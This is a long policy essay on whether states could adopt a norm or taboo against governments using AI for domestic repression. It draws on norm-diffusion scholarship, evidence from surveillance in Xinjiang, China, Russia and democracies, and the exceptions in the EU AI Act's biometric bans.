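# Conditions under which a norm against AI-enabled domestic repression could take hold

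## The proposed norm and how prohibitions between states arise

AI-enabled repression is a government's use of artificial intelligence to watch, sort, intimidate, manipulate or punish its own population in order to suppress dissent or control a group. Some people want states to treat it as forbidden, much as they came to treat slavery and poison gas. Political scientists have learned a fair amount about how such prohibitions arise, though they disagree about how much the prohibitions achieve. Their work offers a way to judge whether a new one could take hold.

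Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for such a prohibition on 26 January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wants democracies first to limit what their own governments may do with AI. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses in defence, so he asks only that they be handled with great care and close oversight. He doubts that existing law is enough, even in the United States. A government that recorded every conversation on every street corner would probably not breach the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and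 piece together the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would therefore support new civil liberties legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

Once democracies have drawn that line for themselves, he would use it as the precedent for "an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI". By powerful AI he means systems that are more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields and run in millions of copies. He thought they could be as little as one or two years away. He argues that using such systems for large-scale surveillance or mass propaganda should, in some cases, count as a crime against humanity, for which individual leaders can stand trial.

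He says much less about how the precedent would spread from democracies to the governments most likely to use AI for repression, beyond hoping that a coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain them. He also concedes that politics has turned against international norms. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. That reasoning does not apply to repression, because a dictatorship may very much want to surveil its own population.

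Amodei has a commercial interest in his proposal. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and he opposes selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China, where some of the company's competitors are based. A taboo that falls hardest on autocracies and leaves democracies free to use AI for defence would suit Anthropic better than many alternatives. But a ban on domestic mass surveillance would close off some government business, and Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that need watching. His interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it gives governments that dislike the proposal an easy reason to dismiss it.

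### Norms, treaties and compliance

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. *The Politics of International Norms* (Stimmer) still gives this as the common usage. *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) divides the definition into three components, all of which a society must share: an actor, an action, and a sense that the action is obligatory. "Nobody should have to live under constant surveillance" is a moral principle because it names no actor. "Governments must not use AI to watch their whole populations" names one, and it becomes a norm once states share the expectation and would condemn a government that defied it. Jurkovich argues that the difference matters in practice because shaming requires someone to blame.

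A prohibitionary norm forbids a practice, whether or not a treaty says so. Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, studied how prohibitions on piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking and aircraft hijacking entered both international law and the criminal law of states. He found two main reasons. Governments acting alone or in pairs could not suppress crimes that crossed borders, and people had moral and emotional motives unrelated to political or economic advantage. The first reason is weak for domestic repression, since a government carries it out on its own territory with its own police, and no neighbour needs help in suppressing it. A norm against it would therefore have to rest mainly on moral motives. Nadelmann also warns that commitment and resources are not enough if enforcement cannot reach the activity. Enforcement would be difficult here, because a program running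 in a ministry's data centre is harder to reach than a slave ship.

A taboo is a prohibitionary norm so strong that governments hardly consider the practice, however useful it might be. The standard example is the first use of nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) defines the taboo as the belief that first use is wrong, not the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. She also calls it a "bright line" norm, meaning that any use, however small, crosses the threshold. The taboo developed without a legal ban. When she wrote, no treaty explicitly prohibited the use of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers had consistently voted against United Nations resolutions that declared it illegal.

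Torture is closer to the reverse case. The United States has ratified the UN Convention Against Torture, yet Jurkovich cites a 2016 Reuters poll in which 63 per cent of American respondents said that torture was often or sometimes justified, and only 15 per cent said that nobody should ever do it. She takes this as evidence that the American public holds no norm against torture. The poll doesn't show whether governments hold one, and she asks among whom a norm is supposed to exist. For AI-enabled repression, the society of states matters first, but a democratic government whose voters see nothing wrong with mass surveillance would have little reason to refrain from it.

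Governments can also break a norm without ending it. Percy and Sandholtz point out in *Why norms rarely die* that compliance fluctuates, interpretations shift and governments carve out exceptions, but the norm usually survives in some form. So a signature, a clean record or a violation does not settle whether a norm exists.

Scholars disagree about what counts as proof of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, since it would otherwise have had no need to explain. Jurkovich thinks that verbal justification is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real evidence is whether violations bring shaming or other social penalties. Her test is harder to pass and seems better suited to surveillance, because governments give reasons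 for nearly everything they do. An official who calls a camera network a counter-terrorism measure may be acknowledging a norm or may only be giving the press an explanation. If other governments censure the network despite some harm to their own interests, that is much stronger evidence of a norm.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors and motives. Their account is still the usual starting point for asking how an idea like Amodei's could become a rule between states.

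Amodei's call belongs to the stage of emergence, in which norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states. Norm entrepreneurs are people or organisations with strong ideas about proper behaviour, and they usually work from a platform such as a campaign group or an international body. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross and had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink explain such people mainly by empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. They add that many entrepreneurs act in line with their interests as they have come to understand them.

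If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and then cascades. Other states then adopt it quickly, often with no domestic movement demanding it. This happens through socialisation. Governments, campaigners and international organisations praise states that conform and censure those that don't, sometimes adding sanctions or incentives. Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for conforming. A government wants legitimacy abroad, partly because citizens judge their rulers by what other countries say about them. It also wants to show that it belongs. Finally, its leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves.

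The final stage is internalisation, when conformity is close to automatic and public debate stops. For example, few people now discuss whether slavery is useful. Much of this internalisation happens through professions and bureaucracies, where people learn in training which actions are unacceptable.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm, which would now mean around 64 of the 193 members of the United Nations. It also matters whether the adopters include critical states, those without whose support the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the land-mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. About 60 states supported the ban by May 1997, and by their count 124 had accepted the treaty that December. The cascade went ahead even though the United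 States refused to join. The number of adopters would be an especially poor guide for AI-enabled repression, because 64 governments with no surveillance industry and no wish to build one could sign a declaration without affecting anyone under surveillance.

The longest worked example is women's suffrage. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York State in 1848, and by 1930 twenty states, about a third of those in existence at the time, had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink report that before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but that afterwards countries did so without it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland moved first, and great powers such as the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan,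 1997), the source of these figures, covered 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that national factors lost influence over the century while international links gained it.

Part of what looks like contagion was coercion. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, calculates that a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform in 28 per cent of the countries that enfranchised women. In the largest group, about 44 per cent, women gained the vote gradually after some men already had it. Teele finds that the timing in these countries depended on politicians who faced real competition and expected women to support their party, and on a movement strong enough to make that expectation credible. She also counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930, where the older study counts twenty, so the one-third threshold depends on how a country and suffrage are defined. She grants that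 after the Second World War a democratic consensus had considerable influence of its own.

Teele found that parties extended the vote when they thought they would gain from it. By the same logic, a ban on AI-enabled repression would appeal to politicians who expect to be in opposition, since it requires rulers to give up a means of staying in power. In a competitive democracy that can be almost any politician, so Amodei's domestic limits have potential supporters, but a one-party state has no party that expects to be in opposition.

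Many norms never reach a tipping point. Some campaigners against slavery and for suffrage also campaigned for temperance, which failed. One explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from Margaret Keck and Sikkink, is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, with a short causal chain between the act and the harm, or when they concern legal equality. Clear and specific norms also seem to do better than vague ones. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, rejects the idea that a norm's content decides whether it spreads, because he thinks gas is no more terrible than other weapons that nobody has outlawed. If Keck and Sikkink are right, a norm against surveillance starts at a disadvantage. Surveillance does not itself injure anyone, and the arrest that follows may come months later and appear to have another cause.

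### The realist objection

Realists in international relations, who explain what states do by power and self-interest, doubt that international norms matter much. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, holds that international rules reflect the distribution of power, rest on the calculations of the great powers and have no independent effect on how states behave. No authority above states enforces the rules, so states follow those that suit them. Mearsheimer was writing about war and peace, not about how governments treat their citizens, but his argument is if anything stronger when applied to repression. One state's surveillance of its own people seldom threatens another state, so other governments have little self-interested reason to object, except when doing so embarrasses a rival.

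Finnemore and Sikkink reply that the contrast between norms and interests is partly false, because following a norm can serve a government's interests and norm entrepreneurs calculate shrewdly how to change what others want. That is fair, but it makes the norm account harder to refute, because almost any behaviour then fits it. The two views make different predictions when a norm conflicts with a prior interest. If the realists are right, weak states and campaigners should be unable to establish a prohibition that the leading powers oppose. Governments should obey a prohibition only while breaking it would be useless or dangerous, and they should condemn violations by their rivals but excuse those by their friends.

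The nuclear record contradicts some of this. In the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons, and Tannenwald shows that the taboo grew through a popular movement, non-nuclear states and the United Nations, despite long resistance from the US government. The stalemate between the superpowers, which a realist would cite as the explanation, came only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. She also reports restraint in cases where the other side could not have deterred an attack. A realist can still call that prudence, and the horror of nuclear war gave everyone a reason for caution that surveillance does not.

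The strongest evidence of a norm against AI-enabled repression would be a government that has the tools, faces serious opposition and has no reason to fear a penalty from abroad, yet still does not use them. Governments censuring an ally for such use, even when this harmed their own interests, would be almost as strong evidence. A treaty whose signatories had never planned to do what it forbids would barely help distinguish the two views. The conclusion also depends on how a norm's strength is measured. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (Lesch and Zimmermann, 2025) observes that scholars who measure it by legal form, compliance or agreement among states have often reached competing conclusions.

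The chances of a prohibition therefore depend on how much governments gain from AI-enabled repression, whether anyone can define it clearly, who campaigns for and against a ban, and which events could shock states into acting. They also depend on what would make a government comply when other states cannot retaliate in kind, whether outsiders could detect violations, and whether suppliers could withhold the tools. Even if all these factors favored a ban, exceptions and reinterpretations could weaken it, as they have weakened older bans.

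## What AI adds to repression and what governments gain from it

Governments give up a practice more readily when it does little for them, so a campaign against AI-enabled repression would be easier if the tools didn't work. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that they work much less well than rulers and vendors pretend, but evidence from China suggests that they work well enough for the police to keep buying them. How much a government gains depends on which part of the work of repression it gives to software and how much it minds punishing innocent people.

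Olvera (2024) points out in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept organised dissent from taking root for decades without AI. But surveillance by informers and officers is expensive, and according to Xu (2020) in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, it damages trust and economic growth. It also requires a large bureaucracy whose members may themselves threaten the dictator. AI offers a ruler a way to manage with fewer informers and officers.

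### From collecting data to detaining people

The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which researchers reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform.

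Surveillance begins with collecting data. The platform receives the locations of phones, identity cards and vehicles, along with data on electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Sensors replace officers who would otherwise have to follow people around. But collection in Xinjiang also created jobs, because officials enter a great deal by hand, including the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres. Good Morning America reported that Zhumgay, a Muslim man, took a job stopping people in the street and recording their personal details because it paid well and came with medical insurance.

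The platform then links each record to a national identity number, so clerks don't have to search separate files. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) lists biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data among the platform's inputs, along with a database of second-hand cars. Ordinary database software can do most of this. AI matters more when the data is speech or free text, as in Amodei's example of a government that transcribes every conversation on the street.

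Identifying people is the clearest example of AI doing something that humans can't. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from its data of a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, that ordered a facial recognition system in August 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people. No police force could memorise so many faces. In Xinjiang, Sania and colleagues found several algorithms that pick out Uyghurs in footage from cameras that feed the platform.

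Prediction means deciding which people to look at more closely. The platform flags someone who uses a phone registered to another person, consumes more electricity than "normal" or leaves their home area without police permission. Officers also receive instructions to investigate the relatives of anyone who has obtained a new phone number. The app labels 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs that hide a user's location. The South China Morning Post reported that the platform alerts the authorities if a profile matches any of 36 "person types". Sania and colleagues cite investigations which found that simple rules determined whom the police detained, so the system apparently used little AI for prediction, even though this is the part that sounds most like machine learning.

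According to a leaked police bulletin, Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance.

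People still had to make the arrests and guard the camps, but the software made them easier to supervise. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and their superiors can track the results. A policeman who quietly avoids acting against a neighbour now leaves a record of an unfinished task, which makes refusal riskier.

Surveillance may have a larger effect on refusal by stopping crowds from forming, so that governments don't have to rely on soldiers being willing to fire on protesters. Martin Beraja, an economist who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*, told Olvera that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can discourage unrest before it starts. Xu similarly expects digital surveillance to make dictators less dependent on the army, and so less exposed to a coup.

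### Effects on protest, arrests and spending

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces protest. They counted 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database of news reports, and compared them with 28,023 contracts that facial recognition firms had won from the police and other security bodies. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading, because police forces buy it in response to protest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

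The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects protest but which the police can't control. They used 18 weather variables, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would see. Protest-friendly weather had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of AI. With an average stock of the technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather was associated with a 0.92-standard-deviation increase in unrest. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the increase in unrest was 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter smaller. Where the police had bought both cameras and software, a comparable increase in the combined stock cut the effect by half or more.

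Cameras alone had no such effect. Neither did facial recognition used by public banks, hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run places just have both more AI and less unrest. The estimate is rough, however, and two of its four versions are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. It also concerns only the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, so it doesn't show how much AI reduced protest overall. In average weather, having more cameras and software together was associated with somewhat more unrest, perhaps because the police buy them where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

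The study also found direct evidence that the technology replaces staff. Police departments hired fewer people a year after buying it, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The state also gained a more productive software industry. Firms that won a security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers.

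Xu, a political scientist, studied how rulers use better information. A dictator who can't tell determined opponents from people who are merely discontented has to keep everyone quiet, for instance with welfare and public services. Better surveillance makes it possible to identify the determined opponents, lock them up and spend less on everyone else, so it should lead to more arrests and less welfare.

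To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance programme that China's Ministry of Public Security introduced at different times in different places. He compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that had the system and counties that didn't. About 40 prefectures finished their population databases and identity-tracking systems early, by 2005. Their counties then raised spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more than the others, depending on the statistical method. Between 2008 and 2012 the ministry completed street-camera systems in some 660 pilot counties and districts. Each of these went on to hold about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. The average was 0.13, so political imprisonment nearly doubled.

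Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with the early digital surveillance systems. A tight budget can't fully explain this, because the shortfall in welfare and similar spending was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending. On this evidence, digital surveillance increases targeted repression and replaces some of the welfare that rulers use to win consent.

The Golden Shield consisted mostly of databases, identity scanners, keyword searches and cameras rather than AI, though the police added facial recognition later. Xu's results therefore show what rulers do when they can identify opponents more easily, and AI should change their behavior in the same direction. The effect may not last, though. By 2017 the pilot counties had no more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people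 had learned to hide.

The findings of fewer police recruits and higher security spending are compatible, since the spending also covers courts and prosecutors, and the two studies cover different years. But it is unclear whether AI has made repression cheaper overall. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, hopes the cost will strain the system, but a government might equally decide that more control is worth the same money.

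Surveillance gives governments some of their control through deterrence, without arrests. Xu found that both digital and in-person surveillance discourage people from taking part in politics (summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar*, 2022). He expects digital surveillance to spread faster because people find it less intrusive and resist it less. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

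### False alarms and fearful data

The strongest argument that AI is less useful for repression than it looks is that when real threats are rare, most of the people it flags will be innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is right 99 per cent of the time and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag 1 per cent of everybody else, about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. The police can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but then they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that no amount of computing power can remove it.

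That claim seems too strong, because a system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would raise only about 100 false alarms in the same population, which police could check by hand. The main obstacle is that it may be impossible to predict a political act that accurately from phone records and electricity bills, however good the software is.

A government that wants to subdue a whole group may also have little reason to avoid false alarms, because detaining innocent members can serve that aim. Officials in Xinjiang interned most of the people on the June 2017 list, and Human Rights Watch found that much of the behaviour treated as suspicious had no clear connection with terrorism or extremism.

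Mistakes in these systems become dangerous for a government when they affect everyone. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. The codes sent some people into quarantine without explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. This worked as the officials intended, but it also showed the public that the codes were not only about health. In November 2022, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December Beijing relaxed most of the rules. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the movement had grown over months despite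 heavy online censorship. The police later detained some of the protesters, and surveillance may have helped more with punishing them than with preventing the protests.

Repression also limits the data available to train AI, because people who fear punishment hide what they think and leave few examples of real dissent. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he found that AI censors were less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been. Yang (2024) warns in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that governments could make up for this by training on text from freer countries. Law is more hopeful that such text won't be enough, because people in China use homophones and coded jokes that rarely appear on foreign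 platforms. He also cites simulations in which outside data did not fully solve the problem.

This weakness affects predicting loyalty and censoring speech, but it hardly affects face matching, because people who hide their opinions still have to show their faces in public. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept a version of this distinction. They think AI is good at confirming who somebody is when the state already has a suspect, but far less reliable at finding unknown opponents among millions of ordinary citizens. Confirming identities may be enough for many governments, because they already know who their leading critics are.

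Companies also overstate the reliability of what they sell, and local officials adjust their figures to please their superiors. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, interviewed security agencies around the world and told Olvera that the agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are. This exaggeration helps governments because people who believe the cameras catch everything will censor themselves, but only until they see the cameras fail.

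After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women went on defying it. The cameras also didn't prevent an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Once deterrence had failed, the regime needed people who were willing to shoot. By Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

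### Where governments use it now

The practice is widespread, though counts of it mix repression with ordinary policing. Olvera cites a 2019 index in which 56 of 176 countries were already using AI in some form to keep cities "safe".

China goes furthest in sorting speech. Platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use language-processing software to scan text and gauge its sentiment, and other models to scan images. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that when a WeChat user joked about this in a private message to a colleague, the message never arrived. AI makes the initial selection, and human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases. Chatbots can also shape what people read. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the Chinese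 language model DeepSeek produces the official narrative on certain topics.

The Moscow metro introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as a quicker way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues found that by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. Many past protesters said officers arrested them shortly before major holidays, when nobody had planned a demonstration. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement agencies from its restrictions.

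Democracies use similar tools. In the United States, number-plate cameras from the company Flock Safety operate in more than 6,000 cities, and many of the cameras belong to businesses and homeowners' associations. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing arrangements allow federal agencies to get round state laws that restrict the data. Officers have to log a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an audit to be useful. In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Bernard (2026) mentions recent scrutiny of tools that would help Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, choose its targets. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, which no specific law regulates.

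After comparing six systems, Sania and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is not confined to autocracies. They show convincingly that police databases in democracies also absorb records collected for other purposes, and that safeguards there can be ineffective. But they looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work, so they can't conclude that the consequences are similar in democracies and autocracies. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, after audits for bias. Beraja's data on imports of surveillance AI also suggest that institutions matter. Weak democracies became less democratic after buying it, whether the seller was Chinese or American, while mature democracies did not. It is unclear whether the technology contributed to this decline or whether leaders who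 were already undermining democracy wanted to buy it.

### The uses that governments defend

Almost no government says it uses AI for repression. Four of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied had a public-safety or law-enforcement justification, and three followed a security crisis. China's embassy in London likewise told the Guardian that the Xinjiang camps were vocational training centres "established for the prevention of terrorism".

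Such explanations are effective because they are often partly true. Governments use the technology to find wanted criminals, manage traffic and monitor pollution. The surveillance software that Beraja and colleagues classified included a tool for parents to find lost children. The Amsterdam program was meant to protect public money, and health codes were meant to slow an epidemic.

AI is most reliable when it matches a face to a photograph on file, and the software works the same way whether the photograph shows a murderer, a missing child or a dissident. Few governments would give up facial recognition altogether, because they would lose all of these uses. The European Court of Human Rights has asked for strict legal safeguards rather than a ban. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras led police to Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a protest on his own. The court ruled in his favour in 2023, holding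 that mass facial recognition violates privacy when those safeguards are missing.

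## Where a ban could draw the line

A government that would never give up facial recognition altogether might still agree to give up some uses of it. But the ban would have to describe those uses so clearly that other governments, judges and police officers could all recognise a violation. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* why some limits in war are much easier to recognise than others. One of his examples is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War.

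### Why "no gas" was a usable line

Schelling began with people who have to reach the same answer without talking. Two strangers dividing $100 this way can both settle on 50–50, because each looks for the answer the other will expect. The answer has to stand out, but it needn't be fair. A retreating army can stop at a river for the same reason. Both sides see the river as a place to make a stand. Once the army is past it, one field looks much like the next, and the enemy will expect the retreat to continue.

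"No gas" needed no explanation, whereas "some gas" would have left the armies to work out how much, where and in what circumstances. They could have allowed it only against soldiers, only for defending forces or only after a warning, and Schelling grants that some of these rules might have been more even-handed. But neither side could have known which rule the other had in mind, and one failed attempt to agree might have ended all restraint. He concludes that tacit limits have to be "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives" and can't be a matter of degree. In Korea, the limit on weapons separated atomic bombs from everything else, because no maximum bomb size would have been obvious to both sides. He thinks conspicuous lines keep some of their influence even when the parties can negotiate.

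In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling adds that only the threat of retaliation in kind could enforce the understanding not to use gas, so a clear line was not enough by itself. A government that watches its own citizens faces no such threat, and it has no opposing army trying to settle on the same line.

Schelling suggests that people who might revolt need a signal so plain that each can be sure the others have seen it, because they are safer when many act at once. A clear ban could give the same kind of signal to judges, engineers, police officers and foreign governments, who would find it easier to object if they expected others to object too. Schelling didn't apply his argument to surveillance, but it seems the best reason for a clear line.

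A clear line is hard to find. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines", but "mass" is a matter of degree. The equivalent of "no gas" in war would be "no surveillance", which no state would accept because every police force uses some surveillance. A ban therefore has to single out some police practices, which it could define by tool, purpose, scale or effect.

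### Four lines and one protest

A Hungarian law of 2025 offers a way to compare them. It made joining a Pride march that the police had banned an infraction. According to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, a statement from a network of digital rights groups, participants risked large fines and the authorities could use facial recognition to identify them. The government banned that June's march in Budapest but, as AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) reported, the city authorities planned to hold it anyway. The march went ahead, and the police later said they would not fine people for attending. Suppose instead that they had filmed the crowd, compared every face with the photographs in a national register and sent out the fines.

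A ban on a tool, such as live facial recognition, would have stopped the police from identifying marchers as they walked past. But officers could have filmed the march, run the same software on the recording later and posted the fines. They could also have used phone location data or checked identity cards in the street. Banning all facial recognition in public places, as AlgorithmWatch's petition asked the EU to do, would rule out searching the recording, but not the other two methods. It would also prevent the police from using facial recognition to identify a murderer caught on a security camera. Legislators therefore come under pressure to add exceptions, and each one moves the rule from a complete ban towards a partial one.

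A ban on using AI to suppress dissent describes the actual wrong much better. It would forbid the fines but still allow the police to search the same crowd for a bomber. Its weakness is that it depends on purpose, and governments describe their own purposes. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* traces Hungary's ban on Pride to a law ostensibly meant to protect children. An outsider would need internal documents or a pattern in whom the police pursued to prove that the stated purpose was false.

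The rule could avoid some of this if it were based on the offence instead of the motive. Governments could agree never to identify people for taking part in a peaceful assembly. That would have covered Budapest, where attendance was itself the offence, and the notices police sent out would have been the evidence. A more careful government would get around the rule by fining the marchers for something else. EDRi points out that the Hungarian law also lets police use facial recognition for minor offences such as jaywalking.

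A limit on scale faces Schelling's problem. The police might have scanned tens of thousands of marchers, compared them with a register of millions and fined a few hundred. A treaty would have to specify which of these numbers it limited. A ban on surveilling "whole populations" might not cover a single march, and it would also allow a government to track 500 leading critics as closely as it liked.

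Drafters could forbid any search without individual suspicion, which would make the line one of kind rather than scale. This would have protected the marchers, since the police had no reason to suspect any of them of a serious crime. Taken literally, it would also forbid searching the crowd for a known bomber, because the software has to measure every face to find his. The rule would have to let the police scan everyone but identify only the person they were looking for.

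A ban defined by a tool's effect, in this case the persecution of a group, would apply to every kind of tool, whatever the government said about its purpose. It would cover Xinjiang, where the police platform helped to send people to internment camps. It probably wouldn't cover Budapest, because a fine, however unjust, is far less severe than what international courts have treated as persecution. Because no one could invoke the ban until the harm was severe, it would do little to stop a government from building the system.

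None of these works as well as "no gas", but some narrower rules come close. One would forbid governments from using biometric software to identify people who attended a peaceful assembly. Another would forbid software that sorts faces by ethnicity. Each combines a tool with a purpose, neither needs a numerical threshold, and a government could obey both and still search for murderers or missing children. But they would leave most of the Xinjiang platform untouched, because it relies heavily on phones, identity cards and electricity records. A campaign would have to choose between a clear ban on a few practices and a vague ban on all mass surveillance.

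### The European bans and their exceptions

The European Union has gone further than anyone else in writing such lines into law. Article 5 of its AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, bans several practices that are part of modern repression. It prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life. It also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

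Many of these bans have gaps for the police. Police may not use software to predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality, but they may use it to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. The ban on reading people's emotions covers workplaces and schools but not police stations. The ban on inferring race or opinions has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

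The EU's rule on live facial recognition started out almost as simple as "no gas". Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* recounts that the European Parliament supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023, but the deal with national governments that December allowed exceptions. Under the final text, police may use live biometric identification in public places only to search for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

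These exceptions apply only if a member state has passed a law permitting such searches. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Attending a banned march isn't on the list of crimes, so live identification of the marchers in Budapest would have been illegal.

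The ban is also narrow, covering only remote, live identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. It does not cover a shopping centre that scans visitors on its own behalf to catch thieves. Article 5 bans the sale of most other systems on its list, but for live facial recognition it bans only use, so a European company may still make and sell the software. The ban also does not apply to Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU policing law.

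The distinction between live and later identification matters most for protests. Asked about Budapest Pride, a European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality under the Act would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or afterwards. The Act classes later identification only as "high-risk", though it does set limits. For example, the police may not use it in an untargeted way without any link to a crime. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind by 16 months, to December 2027, so the weaker rules meant to cover uses the ban allows are not yet in force.

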